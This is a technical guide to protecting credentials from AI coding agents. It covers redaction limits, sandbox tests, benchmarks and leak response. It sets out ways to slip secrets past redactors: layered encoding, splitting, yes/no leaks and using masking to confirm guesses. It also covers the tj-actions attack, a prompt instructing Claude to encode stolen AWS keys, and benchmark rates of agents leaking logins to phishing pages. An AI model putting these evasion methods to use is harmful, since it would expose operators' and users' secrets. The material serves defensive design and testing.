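Patterns are a useful backup for new tokens that nobody registers. GitHub masks signed tokens in JWT format, database connection strings, bearer token headers and several companies' API keys, even if the operator hasn't stored them as secrets. The random session identifiers that many websites use have no fixed format, so the program that creates them has to register them.

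### Why a longer list doesn't solve the problem

A builder could keep adding encodings to the list, but a program can apply one encoding to the result of another. If the redactor supports six encodings, such as base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding, JSON escaping, base32 and the two-byte text that Windows uses, up to three layers give 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 forms of one secret, and up to five layers give 9,330. A few of these are identical, because URL encoding doesn't change hexadecimal text, for example, but each layer of base64 adds more forms, because its output depends on which of three offsets the secret starts at.

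Split secrets are harder to redact than encoded ones. A 20-character secret has 19 places where a program can either cut or not cut, so there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways to divide it. The program can also print the pieces in any order, with any text between them.

The general problem is that a process that holds a secret can apply any reversible function to it before printing the result. For example, it could compress the secret or encrypt it with a key that the attacker also has. Well-encrypted text looks random, so it wouldn't match a list of secrets or a known format.

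A process can also reveal a secret by answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the first bit is a 1. A secret of 20 random letters and digits contains about 119 bits of information, so 120 answers are enough to reconstruct it. The output would be a column of `yes` and `no`, which a harmless test might also print.

The redactor can't solve this by inspecting the program, either. Sim points out that whether arbitrary code will eventually reveal a value is undecidable in general, so no program can give the right answer for all code. A system that refused any code it couldn't prove safe would refuse most of the code a coding agent has to run.

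Sim therefore also records which secrets each run used, under whose identity and through which part of the system. Operators can use these records to identify which runs could have caused a leak, though the records don't prevent one.

### What stronger filters catch

A redactor with a decoder for each of the six encodings can cover all 258 forms without a list of them. It undoes one layer of encoding, searches the result and repeats.

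Gitleaks, a program that searches files and code repositories for secrets, can decode URL encoding, hexadecimal and base64. It continues until it finds nothing more to decode or reaches a limit set by the user. The limit is zero by default, so Gitleaks decodes nothing until the user changes it. Its documentation says that decoding adds very little to scanning time but gives no figures.

Gitleaks doesn't decode hexadecimal text shorter than 32 characters or base64 shorter than 16. Otherwise it would try to decode many ordinary words, since most short words are valid base64. An eight-character password encoded on its own is only 16 characters in hexadecimal and 12 in base64, so Gitleaks wouldn't decode it. A redactor that knows the password can search for those encoded forms directly, so it makes sense to use both methods.

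TruffleHog, another secret scanner, decodes base64, two-byte text and escaped Unicode, and opens a couple of dozen kinds of compressed file. In *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data*, Leon explains why his company added this. AWS access key IDs start with `AKIA`, which becomes `QUtJQ` in base64, and a search of public code on GitHub for those five characters returned over 4,000 results. Leon says most weren't valid keys but many were live, though he is a vendor and gives no exact count. Base64 encodes text in three-byte groups, and the search would have missed any key that didn't start at the beginning of a group.

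A redactor that decodes output has to limit how much it decompresses, because a tiny file can expand to many gigabytes. When it finds a secret inside an encoded block, the simplest response is to mask the whole block, but the agent may have needed the rest. Decoding also doesn't catch secrets that a program encrypts, reveals through yes-or-no answers or prints in separate pieces.

The redactor could instead look for text that seems encoded, without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token, the unit in which a language model reads text. Common words form long tokens, while encoded text breaks into many short ones, so a low average suggests encoding. The method takes little compute, but a coding agent's tool results are full of commit identifiers, checksums and compressed JavaScript, which would probably also have low averages. A low average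 is therefore a better reason to try the decoders than to withhold the text.

**Limiting the output** works even if the redactor doesn't recognize the encoding. If a tool can return only `passed` or `failed`, each result reveals at most one bit. An attacker who can make 20 calls learns at most 20 of the secret's 119 bits from those results, which leaves at least 99, too many to guess. The limit on calls has to apply across sessions, or the attacker can collect the rest later.

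Limiting the length of results doesn't keep secrets out, because a harness that cuts every result to 2,000 characters still leaves room for a 20-character secret. Fixed answers work for a broker that performs one action, such as issuing a refund, but not for a coding agent, which can't fix a failing test if it learns only that the test failed.

**Tracking** follows a secret through a session instead of searching for its text. SlotGuard caught split credentials using a session record that links each secret to simple forms derived from it, later references to it and longer strings that contain it. SlotGuard is fast, taking a median of 14 microseconds to rewrite one turn of an agent's transcript.

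SlotGuard succeeded on the kinds of split the researchers planted, but Xia and Park say the record relies on keywords and patterns, so it isn't a general solution to splitting.

A monitor can also track a secret inside a running program by marking it in memory, along with every value the program computes from it. This catches encodings that nobody has listed, but it slows the program and can miss indirect copies. For example, if the code prints `yes` when a bit of the secret is 1, the monitor doesn't mark `yes`, because the word is a constant that wasn't computed from the secret. The monitor could also mark everything that depends on such a test, but it would soon mark most of the output.

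A simpler version treats everything written by a process that had the secret as sensitive. The harness keeps that output away from public issues, outgoing email and other places where strangers could read it. This is crude, but it doesn't depend on recognising an encoding. However, an agent can no longer post harmless results from those processes, such as a test report, without a person's approval.

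**A language model used as a detector** can recognise transformations that nobody wrote a rule for. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether five models could find security-relevant details in disguised source code. In unencrypted code, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok found nearly all of them. Cohere's model got worse as the disguises became harder, and by the last unencrypted stage it missed 65% and was unsure about the other 35%. All five failed on encrypted code, even when it included the decryption key.

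The task differed from checking tool results, where the model would see a program's output but usually not its code. The failure with encryption should still apply there, since a redactor normally has neither the key nor the encryption routine.

A detector also has to read the unredacted text. If it runs on a model provider's servers, the harness sends the provider the secrets it is meant to hide, so the detector should run locally. SlotGuard has an optional local model that looks for sensitive filenames, which takes a median of 742 milliseconds, about 50,000 times as long as the rest of the rewriting. Hostile text could contain instructions for the detector. An operator could reasonably use a detector to flag suspicious output, but shouldn't rely on it to approve output for release.

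### Masking can confirm a guess

When a redactor masks text, it also reveals that the text matched a secret. Apache Airflow's *Masking sensitive data* describes an extreme case. Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, searches its logs for each password it uses. If a password is the single letter `a`, Airflow replaces every `a` with `***`, and anyone reading the logs can work out the password from the missing letter.

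An agent can test guesses at a password by printing them, as it can with a four-digit PIN. Replacing the password with a realistic fake value doesn't prevent this, because the agent knows what it printed and can see that the output is different.

A hijacked agent can check guesses at a secret by printing them and seeing which ones the redactor removes. This matters most for secrets that the agent's processes don't have. A redactor outside the sandbox may know every password in the vault, including ones that only the credential proxy uses. The agent can then test thousands of guesses at once without contacting the real service, which can lock the account after a few failures. Loading fewer secrets into the redactor reduces this risk, but the redactor then catches fewer leaks.

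Long random secrets remain safe from guessing if the redactor masks only complete matches. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible strings of 20 letters and digits, and a wrong guess doesn't show which characters were right.

Masking partial matches removes that protection. If a redactor masked any four consecutive characters of a secret to catch split secrets, an agent could print all 14.8 million strings of four letters and digits and see which ones are masked. It could then find each further character in at most 62 attempts, or about a thousand attempts for the other 16. The full secret would take about 15 million guesses instead of 7 × 10³⁵.

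Masking four-character fragments of a secret would ruin the text, since they often match by chance. Azure Pipelines never masks part of a secret, so if `abc123` is a secret, `abc` stays visible. Microsoft gives readability as the reason. Leaving fragments visible is also the right choice for security, even though a secret printed in two pieces gets through.

A builder can make guessing harder by counting the redactor's matches in each session. A normal job might print a secret once or twice, so the harness should stop the session and alert the operator if the redactor masks hundreds of separate matches. This won't catch someone who needs only one match to guess a weak password, so passwords still have to be long and random.

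### What happened when attackers faced GitHub's masking

In March 2025, attackers got secrets past GitHub's masking on a large scale through `tj-actions/changed-files`, an add-on for GitHub Actions that lists the files a code change affects. They apparently used an access token belonging to the project's bot account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub action tool spied out secrets and stored them*.

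Most projects refer to an add-on by a version tag, a label that its maintainers can move. GCVE (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that on March 14 and 15 the attackers pointed the tags v1 through v45.0.7 at malicious code. Projects that used those tags then ran the attackers' code without any change to their own files.

GCVE's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* describes how the attackers' code searched the memory of the Runner Worker, the process that runs a GitHub Actions job. GitHub's runner needs the secrets in order to mask them, and the attackers took them from its memory.

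The code then encoded the secrets in base64 twice and printed them in the build log. GitHub's masking covered the plain values and common encodings, but it missed the double encoding. Anyone could read the logs of public repositories and decode the secrets, so the attackers didn't need to send them to their own server. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the secrets the attack could expose.

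A better redactor could have caught this particular output. Each of the three base64 patterns for a secret can itself be encoded in three ways, so nine patterns are enough to find a secret that has been encoded twice. For a 20-byte secret, each of the nine is 34 characters long. Running a decoder twice would also work.

But this would only have forced the attackers to choose another encoding. Anyone can open a GitHub account, store a dummy secret and test which forms the service masks. GitHub's older guide had already warned that masking is "not a true security boundary", because a program can deliberately send a secret to the log. Its example was printing a secret in two pieces, which needs no encoding.

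The same thing could happen in an agent's sandbox. A malicious package could read a key from its environment and print it in a form the redactor doesn't detect. The agent might then copy the output into a public bug report. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt included an instruction for Claude to encode the AWS credentials before sending them, so a filter that searched only for the plain keys would have missed them too.

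Redaction is still useful for accidental leaks, because a program that prints a password by mistake isn't trying to disguise it. The JSON and URL forms, the three base64 patterns and one or two rounds of decoding take little work, and they cover most of the ways ordinary software changes a value. Beyond that, a builder should work on moving credentials out of the agent's processes, because redaction can't stop a hostile process that already holds the secret from leaking it.

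## Test the separation and respond to a leak

A builder can test most of these protections by putting dummy credentials where the real ones would be. The builder looks for them from inside the sandbox, sends some requests that should work and some that shouldn't, and then searches whatever the agent's work has left on disk.

### Prepare the dummy credentials

Each dummy credential should be unique, so that a stray copy shows which place leaked it. Niu and colleagues ended theirs with six random letters and digits. This allows about 2.2 billion endings, so an accidental match is very unlikely.

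Their dummies looked like `CANARY_DB_PASS_2oyOif`, though, which a model could easily guess isn't a real password. A pattern-based redactor would probably miss it too, because it doesn't match the format of any known key. Copying the format of a real key is better, but according to *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a fake can still be recognizable from its prefix, length, checksum or randomness.

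Most of the dummy credentials belong outside the sandbox, in places the agent shouldn't be able to read. Based on Maiti's audit, good places include shell startup files, configuration files that every account can open, and `.env` files. The builder should also put one in the vault.

One credential has to be real, because the proxy must log in to something. A token for a throwaway account with almost no permissions is enough.

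### Search from inside the sandbox

Suppose every dummy contains the letters `zq7x`. On Linux, these commands search the environment, the other processes and the files, then try the metadata address:

```sh
env | grep 'zq7[x]'
cat /proc/[0-9]*/environ /proc/[0-9]*/cmdline 2>/dev/null |
  tr '\0' '\n' | grep 'zq7[x]'
grep -rl 'zq7[x]' / --exclude-dir=proc --exclude-dir=sys 2>/dev/null
curl --noproxy '*' -m 5 http://169.254.169.254/
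```

The brackets stop `grep` from finding its own command line in the process list. The three searches should print nothing, and `curl` should fail to connect. Any reply from the metadata address, even an error page, is a failure because it shows that the sandbox can reach the service. The throwaway token won't contain `zq7x`, so the builder has to search separately for part of that token.

The builder should then put one dummy credential inside the sandbox and run the searches again. If they don't find it, the earlier empty results are not evidence that the sandbox was free of credentials.

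These commands test only the shell. The agent's file tool, hooks and MCP servers may run outside the sandbox, so the builder should try to read the same files through each of them.

Even people who study agent security can leave credentials exposed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, each running in a container as a user with few privileges. The test harness had left API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment. No agent used another vendor's key, but running `env` would have shown them all. In three runs the agent listed the container's processes, and in two of those it saw the command line of the program running the experiment. Any key on that command line would have entered the agent's context.

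### Send requests that should succeed and requests that should fail

| Request from the sandbox | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted service, with the placeholder in the usual header | Success, as the throwaway account | The proxy isn't adding the credential |
| Echo service, with no credential | A reply that contains no credential | The proxy adds the credential for any host |
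| Unrelated service that needs a login, with no credential | An error saying that the credential is missing | If the error says the credential is wrong, the proxy sent one |
| Permitted service, with the placeholder in the body | The service receives the placeholder unchanged, or the proxy refuses | An agent could publish the real credential |
| Any website, ignoring the proxy settings | No connection | Programs can bypass the proxy |

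A strict proxy will rightly refuse the echo service because it isn't on the list of permitted hosts, but this refusal doesn't test whether the proxy keeps the credential away from other permitted hosts. To test that, the builder has to permit the echo service during the test without giving it a credential.

The test needs checks that pass when a request is refused and one that passes when a request succeeds. A sandbox with a broken network connection would pass all the refusal checks, and a sandbox with no protection would pass the success check.

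The same problem affects tests of models. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents fake account details and links to login pages, some genuine and some run by an attacker. When the user asked Claude Opus 4.8 to log in, it gave information to the attacker in 31.2% of the phishing cases and left 6.6% of the genuine logins undone. When the user only asked it to sort an inbox, the leak rate fell to 1.8%, mostly because the model did very little; it also left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone.

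### Search what the agent leaves behind

Next, the agent should do ordinary work that touches credentials, such as debugging a failed connection, reading recent logs and saving notes for a later session. The builder then searches the transcripts, memory files, workspace, outgoing messages, harness logs and proxy logs.

The search should cover the plain text of each dummy credential and its JSON-escaped, URL-encoded and base64 forms. Niu and colleagues searched only for exact matches, so they would have missed a password in a Basic authentication header, where it is encoded in base64.

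Asking the agent whether it leaked anything isn't a substitute for checking a record of what it submitted. Ahmed and colleagues decided each case from such a record and ignored the agent's own account.

To test redaction, the builder can have a command print two strings, a dummy secret that the redactor is configured to replace and a harmless string that it isn't. The transcript should contain a marker in place of the dummy and the full text of the harmless string. If both the marker and the harmless string are missing, the builder is probably searching the wrong file.

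### The Corvic study

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Corvic Security Vault, their own company's product. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance. In the first of two experiments, code in the sandbox could use a connection to FRED, the economic statistics database. In the second, it could use a connection to GitHub.

All 16 probes had the expected security outcome. They covered seven control domains:

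| Control domain | Probes |
|---|---|
| The vault adds the credential only for the right host | 5 |
| Process environment | 2 |
| Files | 2 |
| Unrelated services receive no credential | 2 |
| The calling code can't see the credential | 2 |
| Cloud metadata addresses | 2 |
| The permitted connection works | 1 |

In one probe, the GitHub request had no `Authorization` header just before the code sent it, which confirms that the vault adds the token after the request leaves the process.

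The total of 16 includes the successful GitHub call but not the failed FRED call, in which the vault put the key in a header instead of a query parameter. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connection works separately from whether it leaks, which is reasonable, but a reader who sees "16 of 16" could assume that everything worked.

The failure also weakens the first experiment. The echo services received no key, but this means little without a successful call to FRED to show that the vault was attaching one at all. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem.

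The researchers searched for credentials by their variable names and by the prefixes of common token formats. FRED's keys are plain strings of 32 lowercase letters and digits, so a prefix search would miss them. With a dummy key, the researchers could have searched for the exact value.

They acknowledge that they didn't test redirects, token refresh or a permitted service that becomes malicious. A builder can test all three with a small web server and a dummy credential for it in the vault. The server returns the credential in its reply, redirects the client to a second address, or issues a new token. Neither the dummy credential nor the new token should appear in the sandbox, and the second address should receive no credential.

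The researchers chose their own probes and ran them in their own account, and an outsider might have chosen harder ones. Their other results are more believable because they reported the FRED failure.

#### The risk scores

Each of the study's before-and-after risk scores is a likelihood rating multiplied by an impact rating, both from 1 to 5. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, so a fall from 20 to 10 wouldn't mean the risk had halved.

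The score for finding a credential in the running sandbox fell from 20 to 4 because the vault keeps credentials out of it. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. Each score is the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, so 20 must be 4 × 5 and 15 must be 3 × 5, and probably one rating dropped by one step. A small drop makes sense because the vault hides the token, but the service still allows everything the token permits.

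### What a clean result proves

Suppose an agent completes n trials without a leak, and each trial has the same unknown probability p of leaking. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) ≈ -3
p ≈ 3/n          because ln(1 - p) ≈ -p when p is small
```

| Trials without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
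|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The CapSeal study's limit of 3.7% for about 100 runs is a little higher because it comes from a two-sided interval.)

It therefore takes about 300 clean trials to claim a leak rate under 1%. Even then, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a month could have up to ten leaks a month.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the work the agent will do. Sending one request through a proxy 300 times doesn't count as 300 trials, because the proxy will apply the same rule each time. If a trial leaks, the builder has to fix the cause and restart the count.

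Sixteen random trials would have given a bound of 17%, but Kenney and colleagues picked their probes by hand, and they rightly say that no confidence interval would be meaningful. Hand-picked probes are still the best way to check a proxy's rules, because one wrong result proves that a rule is broken. They can't show how often an agent will leak in normal use, and an attacker won't choose requests at random either.

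### What the benchmarks leave out

Published benchmarks can't yet replace a builder's own tests. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming. They found a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic conditions, meaning ordinary development work and the automated services that build and test code. They list brokered credentials, where the agent never directly holds a long-lived secret, as an open research direction.

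Several companies already sell credential proxies, but independent evidence of how well they work is missing. Jha and colleagues also complain that most security benchmarks test one exchange at a time against an attacker who doesn't adapt, and leave out attacks spread over several steps or sessions.

Neither of the two largest recent tests of credential leaks measured how much a credential vault would help. None of the three agent systems that Niu and colleagues tested had one. The researchers did run the real agent software, whereas many benchmarks use a simplified harness written for the test.

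Ahmed and colleagues give the agent the secrets and measure its judgment. When asked to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 submitted account details in 90.6% of cases where the page had the right hostname but an unencrypted connection, compared with 9.4% where the hostname was misspelled. A credential proxy could block both kinds of login with two fixed rules, one for the hostname and one for encryption. The benchmark is therefore useful for evaluating models that hold credentials, but it provides very little evidence about systems that keep credentials away from the model.

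A useful benchmark would run a real harness with a proxy or broker, pair each attack with a similar legitimate task, and count misuse as well as theft. As an easier first step, Kenney and colleagues suggest running an existing prompt-injection benchmark on an agent that uses a vault. This would replace some of their risk scores with measurements.

### Leave some decoys in place

After the test, a builder can leave a few dummies in the sandbox as decoys that raise an alarm if they turn up in outgoing traffic. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* gives the chance of catching a thief who takes one credential at random:

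```
chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 - β)
```

Here k is the number of decoys, m is the number of real credentials the thief can see, and β is the chance that the detector misses a decoy. With one real key, four decoys and a detector that misses 10% of decoys, the chance of detection is 4/5 × 0.9 = 72%.

If the separation works, m is zero, and every credential a thief finds in the sandbox is a placeholder or a decoy. The formula fails if the thief can tell which credential is real, for example by checking which one the project's code uses. Decoys also have to stay out of files the agent needs, or the agent will waste time trying to log in with them.

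### Respond to a leak

When a real credential reaches a transcript, a log or a stranger, the operator should stop the agent and take five steps in this order:

1. **Revoke** the credential at the service that issued it, then check that the service rejects it.
2. **Replace** it with a new one, with fewer permissions if possible. Store it in the vault, but don't let the agent use it yet.
3. **Read the logs** of the service and the proxy to find out whether anyone used the old one.
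4. **Remove the copies** from transcripts, memory files, logs and code.
5. **Close the path** that the credential took, repeat the test with a dummy, and only then connect the agent to the new credential.

Revocation comes first because it makes every copy useless at once, including those the operator doesn't know about. Leaked keys otherwise tend to keep working. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2019 study of public GitHub repositories that found many secrets were still valid long after they were published.

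The operator shouldn't wait for proof of theft before replacing credentials, either. In 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorized access to its users' stored secrets. It advised affected users to replace them, although it hadn't shown that anyone had copied them all.

Advice differs on whether to revoke a leaked credential before investigating the leak. The security company GitGuardian puts revocation first in its guide to leaks on public GitHub, but one of its blog posts tells teams to find out first what the secret unlocks, whether anyone has misused it and what will break without it. Investigating first suits a team that shares one old key among many programs, where revoking it without checking could take down a production service. An agent should have its own credential, so that revoking it stops only the agent. If other programs do depend on the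 key and the service allows two keys at a time, the operator can create a new one, switch the programs over and revoke the old one minutes later.

A credential proxy makes it easier to spot misuse of a token in the logs. If only the proxy holds the token, every legitimate use should appear in both the proxy's log and the service's log. An entry that appears only in the service's log probably came from someone with a stolen copy. Some services don't record every read, though, so the absence of such entries doesn't prove that nobody used a stolen copy.

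The operator should also look for anything a thief could have left behind. GitHub suggests searching its audit logs for new tokens and for changes to permissions or repository visibility. A token the thief created keeps working after the stolen one is revoked, so the operator needs to revoke it too. One leak can also lead to others. For example, GitGuardian notes that a stolen Slack key can let a thief read messages that contain more passwords.

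#### Why not delete the transcript first

Deleting a transcript that contains a key removes one copy but leaves the key working. The harness may already have sent the key to the model provider dozens of times. Copies may also be in a backup or a log, and an attacker may have one.

Deleting the transcript also destroys the best evidence of the leak. The transcript shows which credential leaked, which command printed it and when, and what the agent did next. The operator needs the time of the leak to know where to start in the service's logs, and the command to prevent another leak the same way.

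Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default, so an operator who finds an old leak should first save a copy of the transcript where the agent and most colleagues can't open it. After the investigation, the operator can replace the key in that copy with a marker.

#### Clean up and close the path

Cleaning up is less urgent once the credential no longer works, but an agent that finds an old token in its memory file may keep trying to use it, and secret scanners will keep flagging it. To find the remaining copies, the operator can reuse the search from the test, with the leaked value and its encoded forms in place of the dummies.

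Deleting a key from a code repository in a new commit leaves it in the earlier commits, and GitGuardian warns that taking down the whole repository still leaves the key in other people's forks. Chen and colleagues found the same with agent skills, where forks kept secrets that the original author had removed. The operator can usually only ask the owners of those forks, and the model provider, to delete the secret from their copies.

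How to close the leak depends on what the transcript shows. If a debugging command printed an environment variable containing a credential, the lasting fix is to move that credential behind the proxy, because a new redaction rule would catch only the forms it was written to match. The operator should then add the same command to the test, so that the test will catch a later change to the harness that reopens the leak.
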